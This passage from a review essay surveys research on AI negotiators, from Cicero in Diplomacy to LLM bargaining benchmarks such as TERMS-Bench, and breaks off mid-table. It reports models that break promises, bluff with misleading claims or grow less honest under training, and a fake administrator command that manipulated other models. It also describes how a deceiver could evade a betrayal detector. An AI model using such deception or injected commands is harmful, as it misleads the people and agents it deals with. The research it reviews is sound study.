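A program can easily check whether a move breaks one of these contracts. Promises in ordinary language are harder to check because they may be vague or conditional. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates with people in English.

Cicero starts with a model trained on human games, which predicts what a person would do given the position and the conversation so far. If England has just promised to retreat, this model makes a retreat likely. Cicero then adjusts the prediction for England's interests. For given expectations about the other players, the calculation is

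probability of a move ∝ human-like probability × exp(value of the move / λ)

where the value is how good the move would be for the player making it. A large λ keeps the prediction close to what the conversation suggests, and a small λ shifts it towards the most profitable move. Suppose that after England's promise the human-like model gives a 90% chance of retreat and a 10% chance of attack, but attacking is worth 0.2 more to England. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of attack rises only to 12%. With λ at 0.1, it rises to 45%. Cicero has no separate test for lies during play, but it can doubt a promise when the other side would gain by breaking it.

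It repeats this calculation to get consistent predictions for the different players, then chooses its own best move, with a slight preference for moves that fit its conversations. That move is the intent for its own units. The intent for the player it is writing to is whichever of that player's likely moves would help Cicero most. A language model writes a message that fits both sets of moves, and filters remove messages that contradict the plan or give away too much of it. Cicero recalculates after every message it sends or receives, so it may break a promise that matched its plan when it wrote the message.

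In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposes a truce to England. If England agrees and asks France to withdraw its fleet, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will pull back too, so it withdraws the fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies to defend the coast, because moving them would make it too vulnerable. Depending on the reply, the same opponent model can therefore lead Cicero to end a fight, continue one, or limit how much it risks on a promise.

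Cicero played 40 games in an online league and scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues entered only the complete program, so the league results don't show how much of this came from predicting people's intentions. They also note that Cicero considered dialogue only for its effect on moves in the current turn and did not model how its messages might affect its relationships with other players over the whole game.

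### Strong play, but little persuasion

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Cicero's strength was mostly tactical. Its first experiment consisted of 180 games among copies of Cicero, in each of which three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of meaningful communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

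DeepMind's negotiators gained much more from communication, but their contracts were binding and could specify exact moves, whereas messages between copies of Cicero were not binding. The interval also includes a gain of nearly one supply centre, so the result doesn't show that talk was useless.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each, and copies of Cicero won 20. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. It also finished with more supply centres than people did in each of the seven roles, averaging 6.0 across the roles, compared with 3.3 for people.

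The players knew that some opponents were programs, and they labelled their own lies. They lied in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of those to other people. (The paper gives 3.7% and 0.6%, but these are shares of all the messages people sent, and they sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other.) The players also seem to have been too suspicious of Cicero. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. But an automatic check found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to one another.

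They were also poor at recognising human lies. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but only five were. All the messages from other people contained 45 lies in total, so picking 162 at random would have found about three.

Cicero was harder to persuade than human players were. People's suggestions changed Cicero's planned moves 8.6% of the time, and other people's 21.1% of the time. This may have protected Cicero from liars, but Wongkamjan and colleagues did not measure how much the lies harmed its results. A player that rarely changes its plans will also turn down some honest offers.

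The automatic check had a precision of 0.51, meaning that about half of the commitments it marked as broken had actually been broken. If a Sanctioning Agent that negotiated in English relied on this check, about half of its permanent punishments would fall on players that had kept their word.

### Offers that are too good to be true

An agent could instead look for signs of betrayal before it acts. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, developed a detector that uses Cicero's estimates of how much each combination of moves is worth to each player. When one player asks another to make a particular move, the detector calculates three quantities:

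bait = recipient's payoff if both do as proposed − its payoff if it keeps its own plan and the proposer does as promised

switch = recipient's payoff if both do as proposed − its payoff if it does so and the proposer breaks the promise

edge = proposer's payoff if it breaks the promise and the recipient does as asked − its payoff if it breaks the promise and the recipient keeps its own plan

Suppose Italy promises to attack Munich if France moves its army out of Burgundy. France values the result at 0.30 if both do as proposed, 0.22 if its army stays and Italy still attacks Munich, and 0.10 if its army leaves and Italy betrays it. The bait is France's gain from leaving if Italy keeps its promise, which is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. The switch is how much worse off France is if it leaves and Italy betrays it than if both do as proposed, which is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If Italy's planned betrayal is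 worth 0.28 to Italy when France leaves and 0.18 when it stays, the edge is the difference, 0.10.

These quantities measure how tempting a betrayal would be, not whether the proposer intends one. They can also be high for an honest plan that leaves one side exposed. The detector therefore passes these values and the wording of the message to a classifier trained on games in which people had marked their own lies.

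On 1,000 human messages containing 80 lies, the classifier caught 19 and raised one false alarm. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the messages directly and caught more than half of the lies, but only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies. Since 8% of all messages were lies, this was barely better than flagging messages at random. The language model was small even for its time, so its poor result is weak evidence about current models. The comparison also doesn't show how much the three quantities helped, because it didn't include a version of the classifier that used only the wording.

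Of the 61 lies the classifier missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal for a move. A deceiver that knew how the classifier worked could keep its promises vague to avoid detection. Wongkamjan and colleagues did not test the classifier against such a deceiver or in live games. They intend it to warn people to reconsider suspicious offers. Such warnings could reduce a player's exposure to betrayal with less risk of conflict than retaliation, because a player who receives a false alarm would reconsider an honest offer and might reject it, but need not start a conflict.

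### General-purpose language models as players

Cicero needed special training on human games. By 2025, general-purpose language models were playing the full game, including the negotiation, without being trained for it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave the models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model they compared played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest. But the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

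The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the basic prompt and 9 of 10 with one that urged it to attack. The models tested were available by mid-2025, so newer ones may play much better. The opponents in the comparison were copies of a small model, so the scores don't measure how language models would do against Cicero or good human players. *DipLLM* (2025) reports a win rate of 22.3% for a language model fine-tuned for the game, but it played the no-press version, in which players can't exchange messages, so the result isn't evidence about negotiation.

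One result suggests that good relations can hold a player back. The other powers regarded o3 much more favourably than Kimi-K2, but o3 led Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points when the players could talk (p = 0.79) and by 3.1 when they could not (p = 0.021). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, which would be a form of accommodation if the allies gave nothing in return. But with only 20 games per model, the two leads are not clearly different, and the experiment did not test the explanation directly.

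Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily messages can change one model's view of another. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then had different models play Turkey and try to improve those relations in a single round of talks. Mistral-Small, another small model, played the other six powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator, ordering the recipient to obey, worked about as often as the best of these methods but improved relations by more than twice as much.

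The earlier agents did not face attacks like the fake command. DeepMind's deviators had to make an agreement that looked worthwhile, and a liar facing Cicero had to make a promise it might plausibly keep. With a fake command, Turkey could change how its opponents regarded it without offering them anything. The experiment recorded only the relationship each power declared towards Turkey, so it doesn't show whether any of them lost territory by trusting it.

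## False signals: feigned desperation, anger and toughness

In the simulations of Bayesian bargainers, a bluffer led its opponent to a false inference, and the researchers could watch the opponent's probabilities change. A language model has no explicit set of probabilities to watch. When it gives way to a counterpart that begs or shouts, it may have concluded that the counterpart can't pay more or is about to walk out, or the emotional wording may have made it more likely to concede without changing what it expects the counterpart to do. The counterpart benefits either way, but more accurate estimates would protect the model only if a false estimate caused the concession.

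### Begging and insults

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, ran an early test on NegotiationArena, a platform where pairs of language models play three games. In the ultimatum game, one player holds $100, the two exchange proposals for splitting it, and both get nothing if they never agree. In the sale, a buyer willing to pay 60 bargains with a seller whose item cost 40, and neither knows the other's figure. In the resource exchange, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other starts with the reverse, and each tries to increase its total.

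In the tests of false signals, both players were copies of GPT-4, and only the second received an extra instruction. One version told it to "fake being desperate" and beg, and another told it to be cunning and to humiliate and insult its opponent. Each pairing played each game 80 times.

Feigned desperation could raise a player's payoff by 20%. In the ultimatum game, a second player without an extra instruction never got more than half the money, while an insulting one got more than half in 82% of the games that had a winner. The insulting player's average payoff was still about $49, much the same as without the insults, because some games ended with no deal. The win rate excludes those games, so a player that got $65 in three games and nothing in a fourth would have a win rate of 100% but an average payoff of $48.75.

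Begging seems to work in the ultimatum game because the proposer accommodates it, not because the proposer changes its estimate of what the second player would accept. Both players know how much money there is, so the proposer mainly has to infer the smallest share the second player would accept. A desperate player should accept less, so a proposer that believed the desperation and cared only about its own money would offer less. But begging made the second player more likely to get over half. Insults could work by changing the proposer's estimate, since an angry player may well refuse a small share.

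The instructions also changed what the second player asked for, which makes both results harder to interpret. In Bianchi and colleagues' printed examples, an ordinary GPT-4 accepts half the money as a generous offer. The insulting version rejects the same offer, demands at least $70 and eventually gets $65. A polite player that demanded $70 might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

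A message can change the other side's offer even if it reveals nothing about the sender's position. In one game, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 a fair split and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible trade. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice and ended up offering most of its money. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that somebody could use such errors deliberately as an attack.

### Aggression that wins and still costs

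An aggressive strategy, like an extortionate one, can outscore its opponent and still earn less than a cooperative strategy. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked GPT-4o to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. They used a basic prompt, a prompt that had the model criticise and revise its strategy, and a prompt that presented the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation.

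The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Prompt | Aggressive player | Its cooperative opponent | Each of two cooperative players | Each of two aggressive players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.09 | 1.55 | 3.00 | 1.81 |
| Criticise and revise | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.20 |
| Story | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.82 | 1.65 |

In every row, the aggressive player outscored its cooperative opponent but earned less than a cooperative player would have in its place. With the basic prompt, the two scores imply that both players defected in 45% to 56% of rounds. Judging only by which player scored higher would make aggression look successful.

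The basic prompt also carries a risk of escalation. Against an aggressive opponent, a player earned more by being aggressive too (1.81) than by cooperating (1.55), so once aggression has spread, no player gains by giving it up alone. With the other two prompts, cooperating was the better reply to aggression.

The programs exchanged no messages, so hostile wording can't explain these results. Many of them looked for patterns in the opponent's moves, which is a simple, order 0 opponent model. But Willis and colleagues didn't compare programs with and without this pattern-seeking, so the experiment shows that aggressive play does harm but gives little evidence about the effect of modelling it.

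Angry language did even worse in a large test of price bargaining. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned emotions to buyers and sellers negotiating over 350 products. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of cases, compared with 15.3% for buyers with no assigned emotion and 28.9% for happy ones. In half the cases, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so pairs that respected their limits could agree at most half the time. Sellers did cut their prices faster for angry buyers, by about 12.7% of the retail price per round instead of 6.3%. But these talks lasted 6 rounds on average instead of 11, so the total reduction probably differed by less.

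The angry buyers rarely benefited from these concessions, because they rejected the deal in 87% of their negotiations. Anger changed the buyers' own behaviour at least as much as the sellers'. The full prompt also told angry agents to "respond firmly", but a version that only named the emotion gave similar deal rates.

The results for angry sellers show the receiver's reaction more clearly. Buyers with no assigned emotion accepted 7.6% of the time when the seller was angry and 16.4% when it was neutral. However, angry sellers also gave smaller discounts in completed deals, about 8% across all buyers compared with 16% from neutral sellers, so the buyers may have been refusing the price rather than the tone.

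All five models in Luca and colleagues' experiment were old by the time it was published, so current ones may react differently. Developers are already trying to use emotion more selectively. *EmoDistill* (2026) trains an agent to choose an emotion that suits the state of the talks and turn it into a bargaining message. It also describes emotion as a possible source of strategic vulnerability.

### An aggressive appearance

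A picture can make a negotiator seem tough without any hostile language. In *Kiss up, Kick down*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) assigned fantasy avatars to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which both accept images. Two copies of the same model took turns proposing how to split a sum of money over four rounds, and each saw both avatars.

GPT-4o claimed less money for itself when its opponent looked aggressive. When its own avatar was the mildest kind, it claimed an average of $57.11 against an equally mild-looking opponent and $51.77 against the most aggressive-looking kind. When its own avatar was the most aggressive kind, the same change in opponent lowered its average claim from $68.90 to $63.77. Claude 3 Haiku's claims depended on the opponent's appearance only when the opponent had just rejected its previous proposal.

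Both models accepted smaller shares from aggressive-looking opponents. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of aggressiveness, the smallest share accepted fell by about $0.96 for GPT-4o and about $0.35 for Haiku. However, the opponents could also see their own avatars, and players with aggressive avatars claimed more for themselves, so the models had smaller offers to accept. This weakens the evidence that the models were submitting to aggressive-looking opponents. GPT-4o's lower claims are also weaker evidence of submission because they are averages over four rounds, and GPT-4o may have been reacting to greedier proposals in the earlier rounds.

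In another experiment, Sun and colleagues used a scripted opponent, but the model saw only its own avatar. Showing the opponent's avatar while keeping the script fixed would isolate the effect of appearance.

The models could recognise an aggressive picture, as their ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Haiku. But nobody asked them whether they expected an aggressive-looking opponent to refuse a low offer, so the study doesn't show that their estimate of its behaviour changed. Expecting a refusal might also have been wrong, because both models were more likely to accept a quarter of the money from the scripted opponent when their own avatar looked aggressive, although GPT-4o became more demanding in the games between two models.

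### Greed and sabotage in a group

With more than two parties, a deceiver can also profit from the others' wish to reach a consensus. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) used a six-party negotiation over a sports development, much like the one that Konishi and colleagues used later. Copies of GPT-4 played all the parties, and the researchers normally told each one to seek a compromise. In some games, they instead told one or two parties to maximise their own score, or told one to sabotage the talks by isolating another. They didn't tell the remaining parties about this.

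| Unusual party | Games with a workable final deal | Games with a deal acceptable to all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 33% |
| Greedy environmental group | 57% | 30% |
| Greedy leading company | 27% | 9% |
| Two greedy beneficiaries | 65% | 15% |
| Saboteur that chose its own target | 63% | Not applicable |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% | Not applicable |

With about 20 games per condition, only the fall to 27% is clearly larger than chance would produce. The study counted breakdowns, but not threats or retaliation. However, the agents reasoned in private scratchpads, which give some evidence of what they believed about one another.

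In one game with a greedy party, the leading company noted that everyone seemed to favour the strictest environmental option. It gave up 7 points to accommodate them and proposed a deal worth 49 to itself, below its minimum of 55, hoping that a 10-point bonus for unanimous agreement would make up the difference. Keeping its preferred environmental option would have brought the total to 56. It seems to have read the other parties' positions correctly and then conceded too much.

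In scratchpads from the sabotage games, agents noticed that one party's proposals were far from the majority's. One agent then built its own proposal around what the others wanted, while another still adopted some of the saboteur's terms. An agent can notice an unusual proposal without recognising sabotage, and a saboteur can avoid standing out. When the saboteur had an assigned target and its demands matched those of the two parties with a veto, it could form a coalition with them, and the target then scored less on average.

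When Abdelnabi and colleagues removed an instruction to infer the other parties' preferences, the share of games ending in a workable deal fell from 81% to 60%. They tested this only with compromising parties. Repeating the greedy and sabotage games without the instruction would have shown whether trying to understand the others also made GPT-4 easier to lead.

### Bluffing by newer models

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reran the NegotiationArena games with models available in late 2025, but without the begging and insults. Some models did much better than others. In the ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of $83.35 out of $100 when it made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini. This result shows a large difference in bargaining strength, but it doesn't measure exploitability, because Gemini had no special knowledge of how its opponent played.

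Opening prices still predicted final prices closely, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a buyer in these games would have learned little about a seller's costs from a high opening price, because sellers tended to open at round numbers such as 50 whatever their costs.

But the correlations probably overstate the anchoring, because Ríos and colleagues rescaled the opening and final prices by the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every sale closed at 45. The rescaled prices would be 0.75 and 0.63 if the seller's cost was 20 and the buyer's limit was 60, but 0.25 and 0.13 if they were 40 and 80. The rescaled prices would be correlated even though the actual prices never changed. Still, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also found that final prices followed the first price named.

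More recent models bluff readily but often fail to profit from it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three others, and varied which side knew the other's reservation value. Another model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness. Average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, which corresponds to claims that are misleading but not outright lies. In one example, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price, barely above cost.

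The uninformed side tended to trust what it was told, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale of credulity. Yet it got the better deal with all five models. Informed sellers captured only 28% to 42% of the available gain, and informed buyers 32% to 37%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side conceded towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening offers. A model can therefore sound credulous without losing money, and a judge can't determine from the conversation how much a false claim changed the price.

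The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more as a seller against an unchanged copy of itself. Prices rose by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and the seller became less honest. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average by trading. This is direct evidence of exploitability, and Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to obtain theirs in poker.

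False beliefs about the seller don't fully explain that loss, because the buyer knew its own limit and could have refused. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, its offers moved past the other side's limit but its messages stayed as bland as before, so a filter that looked only for manipulative language would have missed the change.

### Telling a false belief from a reaction to the words

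An experimenter needs to record an agent's estimate before and after a signal to find out whether the signal changed it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) has each agent report its estimate of its counterpart's reservation value and the probabilities that the counterpart is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The counterpart never sees these reports.

The experimenter must also change the signal while holding the sender's offers fixed. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) comes close to this by replaying a negotiation with and without a sentence in which the agent reveals something, such as its reservation value. The counterpart follows a fixed rule and responds to a revealed reservation value by offering exactly that much. The difference between the two runs shows exactly how much the agent loses by including the sentence if the agent also follows fixed rules, but is only an estimate if the agent is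 a language model, whose replies vary. The same method could measure the effect of a false sentence from the counterpart.

Suppose a seller estimates that a buyer can pay at most 60, and asks for 52. The experimenter replays the negotiation with one added sentence, in which the buyer begs and claims it can't go above 45. If the seller's reported estimate falls to 46 and its price to 45, the lie probably worked by changing the estimate. If the estimate stays at 60 but the price still falls to 45, the seller is reacting to the plea in some other way.

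The seller's reported estimate of the buyer's limit may not have determined its price, since a language model can write down a plausible number and then ignore it. The experimenter can check this by having a source the seller trusts tell it that the buyer's limit really is 60. A seller that had only been fooled about the limit should now hold its price, while one that still drops to 45 is accommodating the buyer.

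## Language models told what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Romain Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce truthfully told language models bargaining over a car what the other side wanted, so a bluff about those wants can't explain any concessions the models made. The models cited the information correctly in their reasoning, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. When only the seller knew the buyer's preferences, the buyer came out ahead.

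### Ten terms and a ranked list

The buyer and seller had to agree on price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. Each side had its own limits on the numerical terms. For example, the buyer could pay between $20,000 and $45,000, and the seller could charge between $25,000 and $55,000.

An agent's utility from a contract x was a weighted sum:

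U(x) = θ · φ(x)

Here φ(x) expresses the terms of the contract as numbers from 0 to 1, and θ holds the agent's private weights, which the researchers drew at random for every trial. A price of $35,000 counts as 0.6 for the buyer because it lies 60% of the way from $20,000 to $45,000. The buyer's weight on price was always negative and the seller's always positive. On a term such as colour, each agent had a positive weight on one favourite option and negative weights on the others.

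The researchers then rescaled each agent's utility so that 1 was its ideal contract and 0 was the worst contract within its limits. They also used the worst contract as the reservation value, so almost any deal within an agent's limits was better for it than no deal.

An informed agent received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible, but not their exact weights. The researchers ran 100 trials in each of four setups, with neither agent informed, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. Both agents were copies of Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may bargain better.

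The list came with advice to treat the other side's critical items as leverage, never give anything away for free, and offer just enough for the other side to accept. But all agents, with or without the list, also had standing instructions that making a deal was important and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers. An agent that made concessions was therefore following part of its prompt.

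### Concessions with and without a return

At each turn, another language model read the agent's reasoning and picked out its beliefs about what the counterpart wanted. A belief counted as accurate if it named one of the counterpart's five most important preferences and got the direction right. Two further measures compare an agent's new offer with its previous one:

concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the counterpart's preferences that the agent mentions
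own gain = average of s × Δ over the agent's own top priorities

Δ is the change in the agent's offer on a term. The direction d is +1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants more of that term and −1 if it believes the counterpart wants less. Likewise, s is +1 if the agent itself wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a late delivery date. It believes the buyer wants a lower price and a luxury interior, which the seller doesn't mind providing. Changing the interior from standard to luxury has a Δ of 1. A $3,000 change in price has a Δ of 0.1, because $3,000 is a tenth of the seller's price range.

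| Seller's new offer | Concession | Own gain |
|---|---|---|
| Luxury interior, price up $3,000 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Luxury interior, same price | 1.0 | 0 |
| Luxury interior, price down $3,000 | 1.1 | −0.05 |

Only the offer in the top row is a compensated concession. In the experiment, when a side made a concession, its own gain on that turn was typically close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions, a pattern that amounts to accommodation.

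However, own gain covers only the agent's own offer. If a seller cuts its price by $3,000 and the buyer replies by accepting a later delivery date, the seller has gained something in return, but the measure records only the price cut. In ordinary haggling over a price, every concession has a negative own gain, so a negative figure is weak evidence of bad bargaining. The comparison between informed and uninformed agents is more useful, although informed agents may mention more of the counterpart's preferences, which would make more of their moves count as concessions.

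### Who gained from the list

The table gives the average utilities with Qwen3-235B.

| Who had the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Total | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is only about 1.7 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of two, but a gain of more than about 0.01 for the seller is also unlikely. The evidence that the information didn't help the seller is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

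DeepSeek-R1 gave a similar result. When only the seller was informed, the buyer's utility rose from 0.640 to 0.710, while the seller's fell from 0.411 to 0.395, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

The averages also seem to leave out talks that ended without a deal. If 22% of buyers had scored 0, their scores would have varied far more than the reported standard errors imply. Counting every failed talk as 0, the value of walking away on this scale, changes the Qwen result. The buyer then averages 0.57 when neither side has the list and 0.56 when the seller has it, so the buyer gains nothing. The seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31. This would be a clearer loss, at about 2.4 standard errors, but much of it comes from failed talks rising from 13% to 22%.

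That rise is hard to interpret. Cosentino and colleagues ran the uninformed condition again in another experiment, and only 5% of the talks failed. The two runs of the same condition differed by 8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 9-point rise after the seller was informed. Pooling the two runs gives a failure rate of 9%, and the 22% with an informed seller does look high by comparison. But with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller made almost no difference: 10% of talks failed with an informed seller and 11% with an uninformed one.

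Even if the rise is real, it may have come from the advice to push hard rather than the list. Testing a seller that received the advice without the list would have separated their effects.

When both sides had the information, it helped them find trades that made their deals more efficient. In the second Qwen experiment, the average distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053. This result does not show whether full disclosure also reduces conflict over a shared resource.

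### Accurate beliefs, generous sellers

By the middle of the talks, informed buyers had a belief accuracy above 0.7. Informed sellers improved more slowly but were also much more accurate than uninformed sellers, so the agents' beliefs weren't the problem. Before any offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller cared most about a higher price, a sedan and annual servicing, and little about the trade-in or down payment, "so those are areas I can push on".

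An agent given a list of the other side's preferences doesn't have to infer them, so its high accuracy shows only that it used the list. Uninformed agents give better evidence of inference, and they did beat chance, but they could have guessed some preferences from their counterpart's role, such as a car seller wanting a higher price.

Buyers did better than sellers even when neither side had a list. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price in return, and prices differed by less than $1,000 on average. Such terms made up more than half of the buyer's utility, while price made up only 17%.

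Qwen sellers tended to make offers that leaned towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers tended to lean away from what they thought the seller wanted. Sellers may have used a list of the other side's preferences to decide what to give, and buyers may have used it to decide what to withhold. With DeepSeek-R1, both sides' offers leaned towards what they thought the other wanted, so the buyers' toughness depended on the model.

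The score for leaning compares each offer with the midpoint of a range. If that is the agent's own permitted range, as in the utility calculation, some of the sellers' apparent generosity comes from how the ranges were set. Sellers could deliver in 7 to 60 days, with a midpoint of 33.5, but buyers couldn't accept more than 30, so every delivery time a buyer could accept would count as generous by the seller.

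### First prices and planned trades

In 123 sedan negotiations pooled from all four conditions, Cosentino and colleagues found that final prices depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much the two sides cared about price. They attribute this to anchoring. But they didn't set the opening prices, so whatever led an agent to open high may also have led it to finish high. Replaying the same negotiation with a different opening price would show how much the opening price itself mattered.

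To make the agents trade, a further experiment required both to fill in a template before each offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and the package that combined them. Among informed agents, the distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract was 0.058 with the template and 0.053 without it. More talks failed with the template (20%, compared with 13%), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

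In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include accessories but needed the trade-in back at $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible swap, but one raised the trade-in value and the other lowered it. The template made each agent plan one trade at a time and didn't require it to consider how that trade fitted with the one the other side had just proposed.

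### What a test of exploitability would add

No buyer in the experiment knew how the seller used its list, and none adapted its play to take advantage of this. The experiment therefore measured accommodation and, to some extent, breakdown, but not exploitability. The researchers recorded no threats or retaliation that would indicate escalation.

To measure exploitability, an experimenter could train one buyer against an informed seller and another against an uninformed seller, each to earn as much as possible over many negotiations. The sellers would stay fixed, and the buyers' true preferences would be the same throughout. Suppose the uninformed seller's utility fell from 0.45 with an ordinary buyer to 0.40 with a trained one, while the informed seller's fell from 0.40 to 0.25. The list of the buyer's preferences would then have raised the seller's exploitability, measured as the drop in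 utility, from 0.05 to 0.15.

A second version could let the buyer write the list. Every list in the car experiment was true, but a buyer writing its own could mark a luxury interior as critical when it hardly cared, then give it up in return for a lower price. The test would also have to vary whether the buyer knows the seller has a list. In the one-sided bargaining conditions of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), one agent learns the other's exact reservation value. The other never finds out, so it has little chance to plan around what the informed agent knows.

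### A counterpart with known rules

When two language models bargain, one may do badly because of its own mistakes or because the other behaves unusually. TERMS-Bench, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, removes this ambiguity by replacing one model with a program. The researchers know exactly how the program decides but don't give the remaining model this information.

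The two sides haggle over one price for up to ten rounds. The program has a hidden type, consisting of its reservation value, its urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. When it makes a new offer, it moves part of the way from its previous price towards its reservation value:

new price = old price − λ × (old price − reservation value) + noise

The step λ is larger if the program is urgent or conciliatory and smaller if it is aggressive. It also depends on how the model has been conceding. For example, with a λ of 0.3, a seller that last asked 80 and has a reservation value of 50 would next ask about 71. The program never accepts a price worse than its reservation value. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them.

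Each of 13 language models played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no price that suited both sides. In the rest, a model's score is the share it captured of the gap between the two sides' reservation values, or 0 if the talks failed. For example, a model that sells at 71 when its own limit is 50 and the buyer's is 80 scores 0.7.

Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal in more than 93% of the talks where one was possible, but their scores ranged from 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.189, worse than the 0.387 scored by a simple rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

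More accurate estimates of the hidden type did not reliably go with better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates but scored 0.601, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and scored 0.639. Estimates also did not become more accurate as the talks went on, though the talks that last ten rounds are probably the hardest, which would make late estimates look worse.

### Inferring the type or acting on it

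To find out where the models lost value, Zhang and colleagues first gave them a summary of the exact Bayesian probabilities for the hidden type, given everything that had happened so far. They then revealed the type itself. Finally, they compared the result with a reference policy computed from the program's rules.

Suppose a model earns 10 by itself, 10.5 when given the probabilities and 14 when given the true type, while the reference policy earns 15. Of the total gap of 5, 10% comes from faulty inference, 70% from uncertainty that would remain even with perfect inference, and 20% from failing to act well on full information. The table below shows the breakdown for four of the models, with the last column filled in by subtraction where necessary.

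| Model | Gap closed by exact probabilities | Further gap closed by the true type | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini can't act on the information it has, while stronger models have trouble deciding under uncertainty. However, the reference policy uses only the probabilities of the types, not the true type. A model that has learned the true type therefore has more information than the policy, which helps explain how Claude Opus 4.7 could beat it.

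A fairer comparison uses the same probabilities for the reference policy and the model, so that any difference comes from how they choose their offers. This difference, the sum of the last two columns, is 82% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, 99% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 106% for GPT-4o-mini. On this reading, all four models lose value mainly in how they act on their beliefs, and much less in how they form them.

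The reference policy's other advantage is that it knows the rules by which the program concedes and accepts. Zhang and colleagues tested how this knowledge affects GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini by revealing a little more at each step. These are the scores when the program sent offers without messages.

| What the model knew | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
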